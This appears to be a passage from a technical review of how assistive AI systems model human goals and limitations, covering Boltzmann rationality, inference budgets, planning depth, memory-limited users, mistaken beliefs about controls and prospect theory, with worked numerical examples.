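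Walking around a coffee spill is not irrational, so β in this use measures how well the model fits the person at that moment. It is therefore not an interpretable parameter in the strict sense, because it does not isolate one element of cognition. This hardly matters for a drone, which only has to give the person more room. An assistant meant to help could infer from a falling β that it has misunderstood something, but not whether the cause is a spill, a new goal or a lapse of memory.

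### People repeat their mistakes

The Boltzmann model also treats a person's errors as independent of each other. Given the goal and the current state, the probability of the next action does not depend on the person's earlier actions. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates the problem with someone who can take one of three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but they take route A four days in a row. If the assistant already knows that they are going to work and dislike long walks, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B for the fifth day, with the same confidence as on the first.

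This can also mislead an assistant about goals. Suppose someone always sets off to the left on their way to the printer, out of habit, and the assistant sees only their first step each morning. At β = 1, four such mornings make the assistant 99.97% sure that the person wants the kettle, because it treats the four steps as independent evidence. But one habit produced all four, so the last three add no evidence and the probability should stay at 88%. Assuming a lower β only delays the mistake. At β = 0.25, the assistant is still more than 99% sure after ten mornings.

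Laidlaw and Dragan's answer is to apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead of single actions:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × J(policy))

J is the total reward that a policy would earn on average, with later rewards counting for less. In this model, the person has picked a policy, probably a fairly good one, and sticks to it, so their actions are evidence of which policy they picked. If they take route A for four days, policies that favour route A become much more probable, and the model predicts route A for the fifth day.

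There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to generate them. The network receives the current state and a short list of random numbers, and each list produces a different policy. Training favours policies that earn a high reward and differ from one another. To predict a particular person, the most successful version used a second network, trained on thousands of simulated games to guess a player's next action from their earlier ones.

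Laidlaw and Dragan tested the policy version of the Boltzmann model on recordings of human pairs from the 2019 Overcooked study, in three of its kitchens. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's moves no better than chance. The policy version did nearly as well as a behaviour clone, although it had trained on no human games and had less than three minutes of play in which to adjust to each person. If a player kept making the same poor move at the same spot, for example, the policy version would learn to predict it.

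The gain in teamwork is less clear. With a simulated human partner, an agent trained with these generated policies scored higher than one trained with a Boltzmann partner. But agents that could remember their partner's earlier moves did about as well as agents that could not, so the improvement does not seem to have come from adapting to the individual. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that the agents with memory were harder to train.

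In all these tests, the model already had the reward function. Laidlaw and Dragan expect better predictions to lead to better inferences about what people want, since a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known is unlikely to recover an unknown one. They left testing this to later work. The benefit seems likely to be greater for long habits than for a single errand. The random numbers that distinguish one policy from another also have no agreed meaning, so the model can recognize a habit without explaining it.

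### Plans that cost too much, and plans that fail

To use the Boltzmann formula, an assistant has to know the value of every action under every candidate goal. These values are quick to compute in a corridor, but in a larger problem the assistant has to solve the whole task once for each goal, including the goals the person does not have.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured this computing time in a maze with locked doors, where a figure wants one of three coloured gems. Each key can be used only once. The maze has around 100,000 possible states. A standard Boltzmann method spent about 55 minutes preparing and still gave each gem a probability of one third throughout.

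The keys also make it possible to fail permanently. In one example, the figure wants the blue gem, which lies behind more than one door. It uses its only key on the nearest door and gets stuck, when it should have collected two more keys first. The goal is fairly obvious to anyone watching. But under the Boltzmann model, opening that door is a terrible action for someone who wants the blue gem, because it puts the gem out of reach. The assistant therefore counts the failed attempt as evidence against the true goal, and calculating more carefully makes it count that evidence more strongly.

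Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' planner avoids both problems by planning only part of the way. It explores a limited number of states, heads for the most promising one it has found, and plans again when it gets there or when something unexpected happens. The limit varies at random between rounds of planning. It can easily open the nearest door without accounting for the two more keys it will need. Because one poor plan produces several poor steps in a row, errors are no longer independent.

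The observer also does less computation. It keeps a small collection of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. After each step, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the step, and it extends a plan only when the person has reached the end of it. In the maze, the method took 3.3 seconds to start and less than a second per step. When the figure had covered a quarter of its path, the method ranked the right gem first 74% of the time.

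That test somewhat favored the method, since it included paths generated by the same kind of planner that the method assumes. Changing how persistently the simulated planners searched lowered the accuracy, in the worst case to 53% three-quarters of the way through the path. The method also needs someone to supply the list of goals and the rules of the maze.

Everyday situations come with no such list, and the alternatives a person rejected can matter as much as what they did. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, give the example of two people at a food truck who share a burrito, taking alternate bites. This suggests that they are close, unless the truck had only one burrito left. Researchers usually list and score the alternatives by hand. Chen and colleagues instead had a language model propose what else the two could have done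 and score each option for how well it met their goal, how much effort it took and how much personal exposure it involved. An explicit inverse planning model then used these scores to infer what the pair wanted or how close they were. Across six experiments with 1,554 people, its inferences tracked readers' judgements of short stories. The calculation takes little compute because it covers only a handful of options, but it can't account for alternatives that the language model fails to suggest.

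### Matching observers and finding the true goal

Bodies and objects make inferring a goal harder still, a difficulty most of this research avoids by treating people as dots on a grid. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of someone rearranging toy blocks with two hands. The model plans on three levels: which block to pick up or put down, how the arms move, and what the blocks do under gravity. The last level matters because a builder can use gravity to move blocks. In one task, removing the right block makes another drop into its final place.

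The model applies a Boltzmann formula to entire plans, so a plan's probability falls exponentially with the energy of its movements. In the main experiment, 60 participants saw pictures of five blocks. In some trials they saw a hand picking up a block and judged which of two final arrangements the builder was aiming for. In others they saw the starting and final arrangements and judged which of two first moves the builder had made. The model's predictions correlated with the participants' average ratings at r = .88. A version without gravity did significantly worse, as did simple rules of thumb and OpenAI's vision-language model GPT-5. People also tended to answer more slowly when the two options were closely matched under the model.

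*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying et al., 2026) reports that inverse planning identifies goals less accurately when it reduces a scene to facts such as "these two objects are touching" and leaves out the physics.

The figure of .88 measures how closely the model agreed with people who were watching. It does not measure how often the model or the participants were right about what the builder intended. Agreement is the right test for a theory of how people understand one another, because such a model should make the same mistakes people do. An assistant, however, has to serve the person who is acting. If someone looking for their phone takes a route that would make any onlooker think they want their keys, a model that matches onlookers perfectly will bring the keys instead of the phone.

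Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how closely each method matched human judgements and how well it identified the true goal. The method that matched people better was not always better at identifying the goal. On ten paths through the maze, their method correlated with the judgements of eight people at r = 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann method that was given the paths in advance to make its calculations feasible. On a separate set of paths with known goals, their method led by 74% to 44% after a quarter of the path, but the Boltzmann method led by 80% to 74% after three-quarters.

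They also ran the test that matters most for an assistant, using paths made by real people, but only five took part. Three-quarters of the way through, the method's top choice was the person's actual goal 79% of the time in the maze, with three gems to choose from, and 73% of the time in a game of stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words.

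## Measuring how far ahead a person plans

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' planner searches a limited distance ahead before it acts, and the limit varies at random. An assistant could help a person better with an estimate of how far ahead that person tends to plan. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate this distance from behaviour. They introduce the problem with a maze that contains a blue star and, in some versions, an orange one.

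When only the blue star is available, the agent goes to it. When the blue and orange stars are both available, it goes to the orange one, so it apparently prefers orange. In a third version, the orange star is no further away, but finding the route takes more searching, and the agent settles for blue. Someone who saw only the third version would think the agent preferred blue, but after seeing all three they could work out that it prefers orange and doesn't search far enough to find it.

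A Boltzmann model can't explain this pattern. It makes the probability of an action depend on the action's true value, which the agent would know only if it had already solved the maze. Suppose the orange star is worth 4 units more than the blue one, after subtracting the penalty for walking. At β = 0.74, the model predicts that the agent will choose orange 95% of the time. The walk is the same length in the harder maze, so the prediction there is also 95%. An assistant could assume a lower β for the harder maze, but that only makes the choice more random. Even at β = 0, the agent would choose orange half the time. To predict a steady preference for blue, the assistant has to change the reward function, and then its prediction for the easier maze is wrong.

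### Adding up the possible budgets

Jacob and colleagues' alternative is the latent inference budget model. The budget is "latent" because nobody directly observes how much computation a person does. At each step, the modelled person draws a budget, runs a search for that long and then chooses an action using whatever the search has found so far. Since the assistant doesn't know which budget the person drew, it adds up the possibilities:

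P(action | state) = Σ P(b | η) × P(action | state, R, b)

The sum runs over every possible budget b. R is the person's reward function, and η describes how often they have each budget.

Suppose the agent in the maze has a small budget 70% of the time and a large one 30% of the time. In the easy maze, either budget is enough to find the orange star, and the agent goes there 95% of the time. In the hard maze, it goes there 95% of the time with the large budget but 5% of the time with the small one. Its overall probability of going to the orange star in the hard maze is therefore 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95, or 32%, even though its preferences are the same in both mazes.

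An assistant can use the same numbers to infer the agent's budget from its choice. If the agent heads for blue in the hard maze, the probability that it had the small budget on that occasion rises from 70% to 98%. If it heads for orange in the easy maze, the probability stays at 70%, because that choice is equally likely under either budget.

To fit the model to a set of records, Jacob and colleagues look for the R and η that make the recorded actions most likely. They take the logarithm of each action's probability and add the results:

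log-likelihood = Σ log [ Σ P(b | η) × P(action | state, R, b) ]

The outer sum covers every recorded action, and the inner sum covers every budget. Many people can share one reward function, such as wanting to win at chess, while each person or group has its own η.

The interpretable parameter is therefore η, which describes a range of budgets rather than a single budget. The model draws a new budget at every step, so each move is a fresh decision and only the tendency to search a little or a lot persists. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' planner, by contrast, can follow one poor plan for several moves.

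### One search for every budget

To compute the inner sum, the assistant seems to need a separate search for each budget. For budgets from 1 to 20 steps, these searches would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps in total.

Jacob and colleagues use *anytime algorithms*, which can stop at any point and still give an answer. They define such an algorithm as one that produces a series of intermediate results, can compute each from the previous one in a constant amount of time, and can use any of them to choose an action. A 20-step search therefore produces the results of every shorter search along the way. The assistant runs it once and records what the person would have done if they had stopped after each step, so it doesn't need a separate search for each length. According to MIT News, the method compares these answers with the person's actual decisions to identify the step at which they stopped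 planning.

This efficiency depends on the algorithm resembling human search. If someone considers their options in a very different order from the algorithm, the best-fitting budget may not correspond to anything they did.

### Simulated mazes

The first test used larger mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. The simulated agents used *breadth-first search*, which considers every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on. They scored each position with a rough formula that used the exits' rewards and distances but ignored the walls. An agent with a budget of 5 looked for the best-scoring position it could reach in five moves and usually started towards it.

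Jacob and colleagues created five such agents, with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. They then tried to recover the budgets and the exits' rewards from the agents' movements. Their model recovered the budgets almost perfectly. The Boltzmann model's estimates of β did not differ significantly between the five agents, although one looked twenty times as far ahead as another.

The budget model also predicted 44% of the agents' next moves in new situations, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that always searched 20 steps. Random guessing among four directions should score about 25%, so the budget model's lead is partly due to the other two models scoring below chance.

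The more basic limitation is that the model itself generated the data, so the agents used exactly the search and the scoring formula that it assumed. Jacob and colleagues call this a teaching example, and it shows that the fitting method works when its assumptions are true. They attribute the remaining errors to the estimated rewards. Even in these ideal conditions, the method revealed more about how far the agents searched than about what they wanted, and an assistant most needs to know what they wanted.

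### Naming colours

The second test used records of a game between two people, which Monroe and colleagues had collected in 2017. A speaker and a listener both see three colours, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker describes the target, and the listener tries to pick it out. The records cover 948 games of about 50 rounds each.

A speaker may have to consider the other colours when naming a target. Suppose the target is a bluish purple and the others are a redder purple and a green. Most people would call the target "purple", but that would leave the listener guessing between two colours. "Blue" would be more helpful, even though it is a less natural name for the target.

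The *rational speech acts* model divides this reasoning into rounds. It starts with a literal listener, who considers only what a word ordinarily means. A speaker who reasons for one round chooses each word with probability proportional to the chance that this listener will pick the target. If the chance is 50% for "purple" and 80% for "blue", the speaker says "blue" with probability 0.8/(0.5 + 0.8), or about 62%. A listener can then reason about that speaker, another speaker can reason about that listener, and so on. Each round builds on the last, so this is an anytime algorithm whose budget is the number of rounds.

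Jacob and colleagues used neural networks for the literal speaker and listener, and grouped the games by how similar the three colours were and, separately, by how often each pair of players succeeded. The inferred budgets were plausible for both groupings. Speakers seemed to think about the listener only when the colours were hardest to tell apart. The least successful players looked like purely literal speakers, and the more successful ones looked like a mixture of literal speakers and speakers who reasoned about the listener.

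But the budgets hardly improved the prediction of which colour a speaker meant. With the games grouped by skill, the budget model was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a model that fixed the reasoning at one round and fitted a Boltzmann parameter instead. Only a tenth of the game rounds were set aside for testing, so the difference is about five rounds. With the games grouped by difficulty, the budget model scored 82.7% and the fixed-reasoning model 83.5%. A literal listener with no budget scored 83.3%.

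The budget model did somewhat better at predicting which colour the listener would pick. It led 83.1% to 82.3% in the grouping by skill, but again trailed in the grouping by difficulty, 82.1% to 82.7%.

### Choosing chess moves

For chess, Jacob and colleagues needed a search that people might plausibly carry out, so they chose *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each round starts at the current position and follows promising moves down the tree until it reaches a new position. A neural network estimates who is winning there, and the search uses this estimate to update the value assigned to every move that led to that position.

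At each point in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × π × √N / (n + 1)

Q is the move's average result so far, and π is the probability that a network trained on human games gives the move. N is the number of times the search has tried any move from that position, and n is the number of times it has tried this one. The last term is a bonus, scaled by c, that favours natural-looking moves at first and shrinks as the search examines them.

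Suppose the network gives an obvious capture a probability of 60% and a quiet move 5%. With c = 1, after nine looks at the capture and none at the quiet move, the capture's bonus is 0.18 and the quiet move's is 0.15. If the search has found a reply that lowers the capture's average result to −0.1, while the quiet move still has its starting value of 0, the quiet move has the higher total, 0.15 against 0.08, and gets its first look. A player with a small budget would probably have stopped before this and captured.

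Jacob and colleagues trained their networks on about 6 million moves from the chess website Lichess. They then fitted budgets to a smaller set of games by players in three rating ranges, from 800 to 2200 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game.

The gain in prediction was again modest. The network alone matched 42.06% of human moves, and adding a fixed amount of search raised this to 43.64%. Fitting budgets to players of different ratings gave 44.17%, compared with 43.77% for an existing method that fits c instead of the budget. That is a difference of about 48 moves in a test set of 12,040. The budget model also led by 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points when the researchers grouped the games by the opponent's rating and by the time limit, respectively.

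The budgets are therefore more useful for describing people than for predicting what they will do. A network can be almost as accurate without showing that a player thinks longer against a strong opponent. Jacob told MIT News that he and his colleagues had not expected the algorithm to pick up such patterns naturally. But they estimated budgets for groups of players, and an assistant would need an estimate for one person, perhaps from only a few decisions.

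None of the three experiments included an assistant. Jacob and colleagues suggest that if an assistant knew the agent's budget in the maze with the stars, it could give the agent a "targeted hint" at the start to move right. They did not test whether such hints help people.

### Where search improves predictions

Larger chess models give a better idea of when it is useful to represent a person's search. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a network called Allie on 91 million human games. Allie predicts which move a person would play in a position and how long they would think about it. Its predicted times correlated with the real ones at r = 0.697. Allie can then search each position in proportion to the predicted time.

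The search barely affected how often Allie chose the same move as a human. Allie matched 55.9% of human moves with search and 55.7% without, and a fixed amount of search did just as well as a variable one. Most of the small improvement came with players rated 2300 or above. Search mattered more in 7,483 live games in which Allie was supposed to play at its opponent's level. The average gap between its strength and its opponent's was 127 rating points without search, 80 with a fixed amount and 49 with an amount that varied with human thinking time.

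*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) measured the value of search more directly. A network trained on human games proposes 16 plausible moves, a chess engine scores them, and a small model uses the scores to adjust the network's predictions. Carlson trained versions with and without the engine's scores on the same games. The scores reduced the penalty for poor predictions by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6% for those above 3000. They helped most when the network's top prediction was a tactical mistake that the player had avoided. In a similar comparison for the board game Go, the gain was about 2% for professionals and almost zero for strong amateurs.

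Jacob and colleagues found that search improved predictions for players rated well below 2300. However, their network was much smaller than Allie and had trained on far fewer moves, so the search may have been making up for the network's weaknesses. A good enough network may already capture the effects of the little searching most people do. But an assistant would still need an explicit search budget to tell a short search from an unusual preference.

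### Planning depth and expertise

To use a budget in this way, an assistant would have to know that the budget measures planning. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to check this. In the game it studied, two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 10¹⁶ possible positions, so there is plenty of room to plan.

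In their model, the player judges a position by counting features such as three pieces in a row, each with its own weight. The player then explores a tree of possible continuations, starting with the most promising and dropping those that look bad. On each move, the player overlooks some features at random. The researchers define planning depth as the length of the best sequence of moves in the tree, counting both players' moves.

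The model correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves that 40 people made when playing each other. The researchers also compared it with response times and eye movements, which they had not used to fit it. People tended to take longer in positions where the model searched more (average correlation 0.35). In a smaller eye-tracking experiment with ten people, they tended to look at the squares that the model considered (average correlation 0.54). Jacob and colleagues had no such evidence about what people were doing before they moved.

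Thirty people then played over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer features. Their ratings improved by 90 points in total, of which the researchers attributed 36 to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. The weights they gave to the features did not improve. Planning depth and attention also improved among 1,000 users who played a mobile version for fun.

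Separating depth from attention helps an assistant choose what help to give. A player who misses a row of three needs someone to point it out, while a player who stops searching too soon needs to see what happens a few moves later. Depth and attention can also change in opposite directions. When people had 20 seconds per move instead of 5, they planned further ahead but overlooked more, and they played no better. An assistant that estimated only depth would have predicted better play. *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making* similarly separates depth from random error, and finds that older adults planned about 0.3 fewer steps ahead than younger ones after accounting for that error.

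The model's estimates of planning depth are harder to interpret. They were mostly between 4 and 6 moves, more than players themselves reported. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that the model plans later moves only loosely and often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing. The estimates fell under a rule that stopped the search earlier. Players' choices alone could not determine the right stopping rule, but experienced players still planned further ahead than beginners under a range of rules.

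Other research suggests that beginners look only about one move ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented or collected 121 games of this general type, nearly all of them new to the participants. They asked 238 people to judge, before playing, how likely each side was to win. A model that simulated about six quick games, looking only one move ahead at each turn, explained 81% of the variation in these judgements. A version based on van Opheusden and colleagues' model, which looked about five moves ahead and scored positions in a more sophisticated way, explained 65%. The one-move model also generally matched how people chose moves in their first game.

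Van Opheusden and colleagues' participants planned about five moves ahead on average, even in their first session. They had more practice by then than someone playing a first game, but the two models also count steps and score positions differently. A change in depth within one model is therefore better evidence than the depth estimate itself. The same caution applies to *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), which reports that language models search less deeply than people in the four-in-a-row game. It takes the language models' depth from their written reasoning, but the human figure is the 4 to 6 moves that van Opheusden and colleagues inferred from play.

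### Depth changes with the problem

A person's planning depth also varies from one problem to the next. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, gave people 90 puzzles on their phones. In each puzzle, players had to trace a path through all the gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. They could solve the easiest puzzles by always heading for the nearest gem. In others this led to a dead end, and they had to plan a route through up to eight gems at once.

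The researchers compared the paths of 65 people with those of eight simulated planners, which looked from one to eight gems ahead. They used only the part of each path before the person first backed up, because it best reflected the original plan. In every group of puzzles, people's paths best matched those of the planner that looked only as far ahead as the puzzles required. Some of this match is to be expected, because anyone who solves a puzzle without backing up will look more like a planner that can solve it than like one that can't. But no single planning depth described people across all the puzzles, so an assistant that saw someone plan one gem ahead in an easy puzzle would be wrong to expect the same in a hard one.

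People also seem to decide when thinking is worthwhile. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that players in more than 12 million online chess games spent longer on positions where further thought was more likely to help. The pattern was stronger among better players. An assistant could therefore learn something about a person's budget from a long pause before they act, and perhaps from where they look. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* estimates whether people are planning a route to one, two, three or four goals by comparing where they look with the shortest route through each number of goals.

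In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let the planning depth vary within a single task. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour, and the standard version assumes that people take the whole future into account. Kim and colleagues instead trained several policies that shared one reward function but added up its rewards over different numbers of steps. They then trained a small network to set the weight of each policy based on the current situation.

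The data were recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. For the road crossing, the standard method predicted 54.9% of people's actions, a single policy with a limited planning depth predicted 61.0%, and the full model predicted 64.7%. A version that kept the same mixture of depths throughout each attempt predicted 61.7%, so letting the depth change from moment to moment added about three percentage points. For the highway, the full model predicted 71.8% and the standard method 62.9%.

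Behaviour cloning, which has no reward function or planning depth, beat the full model in both tasks, with 68.9% and 79.4%. A simple rule based on the time left before a collision also beat it on the highway. The full model's advantage is that it estimates how far ahead someone is looking, but these estimates were not very stable. Kim and colleagues measured, among other things, how much a driver's planning depth changes when there is a car ahead. When they retrained the model on the same recordings, the new values agreed only weakly with the old ones.

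Some tasks would not reveal how far ahead a person plans, even with a perfect model. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) showed this with simulated planners that looked one, two or three steps ahead. Before choosing a path through a branching tree, the planners could pay to reveal the reward at any point in it. In trees with two levels, the three kinds of planner behaved alike, and exact Bayesian inference identified the right kind a third of the time, no better than guessing. In trees with five levels, it was right 69% of the time.

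The researchers also tried to infer how many revealed rewards each planner could remember. They couldn't do this in the shallowest trees either, but it became possible in deeper ones, where the planners had more rewards to look at and potentially forget.

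## False beliefs, forgetting and attitudes to risk

People can plan as far ahead as a task requires and still do badly because their beliefs about the world are wrong. For example, someone looking for their phone may search the wrong rooms because they have forgotten that they took a call in the kitchen. *Computational rationality* explains such behaviour by assuming that people choose the best actions given their beliefs and the limits of their minds. An assistant based on this theory tries to infer what is distorting a person's beliefs, because the distortion determines which mistakes they will make next.

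### Acting on a faulty memory

A small inference budget is one limit of this kind, and a poor memory is another. Zhu and colleagues simulate a user who acts sensibly on whatever they still remember. Three things happen at every step:

new memory ~ f_θ(old memory, new observation, last action)

belief = P(state | new memory)

P(action | belief) ∝ exp(β × Q_θ(belief, action))

The sign ~ means a random draw. In the first line, f_θ is a rule that stores what the user has just seen and then lets some stored observations decay at a rate set by θ. The second line turns the remaining memories into a probability for each state of the world. The third is the Boltzmann formula, but Q_θ is the value of an action to someone with this belief and this rate of forgetting, which means the modelled user has learned to allow for their own bad memory.

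The model recalculates the user's belief at each step from everything the user still remembers, because forgetting an observation also removes its effect on the belief. Without forgetting, a person can simply combine their previous belief with the latest observation, as the searcher did after finding nothing in the coat.

Zhu and colleagues tested the model in a T-maze, a classic test of working memory. The user starts in a corridor with a room at the bottom and a junction at the top. An object in the room, such as a ball, shows which arm of the junction to choose. The user sees only the 3-by-3 block of squares around them, so they have to look at the object, remember it and walk to the matching arm. The correct arm earns up to 1 point, less if the journey is slow, and the wrong arm earns nothing. At each step, every stored sighting of the object vanishes with probability θ.

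With a perfect memory (θ = 0), the user takes one step down, sees the object and goes straight to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4, they stay to look at the object several times before leaving. At θ = 0.7, they forget it on the way and go back to check. At θ = 1, they guess without looking.

A rough calculation shows why extra looks help some users and not others. Suppose a sighting has three chances to vanish before the user reaches the junction. At θ = 0.4, it survives with probability 0.6³, or 22%. If the user had started looking two steps earlier, they would also have two older sightings, with survival probabilities of 13% and 8%, and the chance that at least one of the three survives would be 37%. At θ = 0.7, the two extra looks raise the chance only from 3% to 4%.

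A Boltzmann model with perfect memory and a low β could produce as many wasted steps, but they would be scattered at random. This user's detours lead back to one room, and a reminder could prevent them.

### Inferring the memory and the forgetting rate together

To use this model, an assistant has to estimate both θ and what the user remembers at the moment. Zhu and colleagues do this with a *nested particle filter*. A particle is one concrete guess, with a weight that represents how plausible it is. The outer particles are guesses at θ. Each of them has its own inner particles, which are guesses at what a user with that θ now remembers. After each action, the filter goes through four steps:

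1. It applies a random round of forgetting to every guessed memory, at the rate that goes with it.
2. It works out the belief that each memory would produce.
3. It calculates how likely the user's action was under that belief, and multiplies the memory's weight by the result.
4. It multiplies the weight of each θ by the average likelihood across its memories, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

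Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.7. The user has seen the ball only once, has since had two chances to forget it, and now turns back towards the room. Assume that someone who remembered the ball would turn back 5% of the time, and someone who had forgotten it 80% of the time. If θ is 0.2, there is a 36% chance that the user has forgotten the ball and a 32% chance that they turn back. If θ is 0.7, these chances are 91% and 73%. Seeing the user turn back therefore raises the probability that θ is 0.7 from 50% to 70%, and the probability that the user has forgotten the ball from 64% to 97%. One action is fairly weak evidence about the user's memory in general, but it can be enough to justify a reminder.

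An exact calculation would have to cover every possible sequence of memories, and the computation required grows faster than exponentially with time. The filter tracks only a fixed number of guesses, and it considers only values of θ for which the researchers have already trained a policy, because training one is slow.

In the tests, the filter tracked simulated users for 100 steps, spread over several trips through the maze. The final estimate of θ, which runs from 0 to 1, was wrong by 0.0087 on average. After 45 steps, 90% of the initial error had gone, and most of the improvement came within the first two or three trips. In one run with a user whose θ was 0.4, the estimate wavered between 0.4 and 0.6, because the two rates can lead to similar actions. The final error is so small partly because the filter had eleven candidate values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which always included the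 true one.

### Silence, reminders and advice

Zhu and colleagues' assistant relies on this filter. It can stay silent, give a reminder or recommend a move. It observes the whole maze and the user's actions, but has to infer θ and what the user remembers. It learned through reinforcement learning only which kind of help to give, and fixed rules determine the content.

The assistant mostly left users with good memories alone, and favoured advice when forgetting was severe. In the plotted runs, it reminded moderately forgetful users near the end of a trip, shortly before the turn, when they had little time left to forget again. A user with no memory got only advice, on the last step.

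This policy depends on how the researchers assumed users would react. Their simulated users always believe a reminder, but follow advice only when they are unsure what to do. A user who has forgotten the ball is likely to be unsure at the junction, so advice tends to work where reminders fail. A real person might ignore both, or resent being told where to turn.

Every user in these experiments was simulated. The filter was also given the rules of the maze and the form of the forgetting, and had to infer only θ and the current memory. Zhu and colleagues accept that their memory model is probably too simple for real people. In the maze, a memory can only disappear, whereas a person can also have a false one, such as clearly remembering leaving their phone in their coat today when they actually did so yesterday. The results also show which help the assistant gave, but not how much it improved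 the users' performance.

### What people think the controls do

Someone who brakes hard on an icy road may see the road clearly and remember everything, but be wrong about how the car will respond. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer this kind of mistake from behaviour and correct for it.

Researchers first watch people do tasks with known goals. They assume that each person chooses actions according to the Boltzmann formula, using the values those actions would have if the system worked as the person thinks. They then look for the beliefs that make the recorded actions most likely.

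If people are all heading for the same target, the absurd belief that every button leads straight to it would explain everything they do. Reddy and colleagues avoid this by recording people with several different targets, since one button can't lead to all of them. They can also assume that people expect only results that some control could really produce.

The assistant then applies this rule to each command:

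executed action = the action a that minimizes D( T_person(next state | state, command) ‖ T_real(next state | state, a) )

T_person gives the results the person expects, and T_real gives the actual results. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. One simulated user presses "left" on a grid where that button moves them down. Once the assistant infers that this user expects to go left, it substitutes the button that does go left, without needing to know the user's destination.

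Reddy and colleagues tried this with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags using a main engine and two side thrusters. The players often crashed. Their play was best explained by a belief that the game was slower, with weaker forces. When the assistant translated their commands, they had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. They also made 84 control actions a minute instead of 18, which helped them keep the craft steady.

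The assistant used a model fitted to the pooled games of earlier players, so it did not tailor its help to each player. When Reddy and colleagues later fitted a model to each player's own games, they got the same result, so these players seem to have shared one misconception. But the players may have had no misconception at all. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may understand a system and still plan with a simplified version of it, because the real one takes too much computation. The assistant also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier for anyone to fly. Which explanation is right matters if the assistant is meant to teach, because a lesson on the game's physics would help someone with a false belief but not someone who can't react fast enough.

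A person's false beliefs also affect what an assistant learns about their goals. In simulations, a standard method that ignored these beliefs inferred the wrong reward function, while a method that first learned the beliefs from known tasks inferred an accurate one. Estimating beliefs and rewards together worked much worse than this two-stage approach. An assistant would therefore benefit from first watching a person do something whose purpose is obvious.

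Similar reasoning applies to physical limits. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) infer which of a simulated robot's joints are restricted by watching it carry an object with a second robot. The second robot's movements can reveal a weakness in the first by compensating for it.

### How people weigh risks

A person may also remember the facts and understand the controls, but give too much or too little weight to an unlikely result. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, studied this with a robot arm that helps people stack five cups. A stable tower earns 20 points and never falls. Another design takes less work and earns 105 points if it stands, but it collapses 80% of the time and then earns nothing. Most people build the stable tower, even though the other design earns 21 points on average, one point more.

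A Boltzmann model based on average points can't predict this, because no value of β makes the worse option the most likely one, as the researchers explain in a post for the Stanford AI Lab.

Kwon and colleagues instead use *cumulative prospect theory*, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. It changes both the rewards and the probabilities before combining them:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and −λ × (−x)^η for losses

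w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When α is below 1, each extra point adds less value than the one before. When λ is above 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. When γ is below 1, small probabilities seem larger than they are, and large ones smaller. Losses have their own γ, and when there are several possible results, the weights apply to cumulative probabilities. The person then chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using the distorted value instead of the average reward.

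Suppose α = 0.88 and the person judges probabilities correctly. The stable tower is then worth 20^0.88 = 14.0 and the risky one 0.2 × 105^0.88 = 12.0, so the person chooses the stable one. But if γ = 0.61, the person treats a 20% chance as 26%, which raises the risky tower's value to 15.7, and the person chooses that one instead. Tversky and Kahneman reported these values of α and γ, but together they predict the wrong tower. An assistant therefore can't just take its parameters from the literature, and Kwon and colleagues fitted theirs to people's choices.

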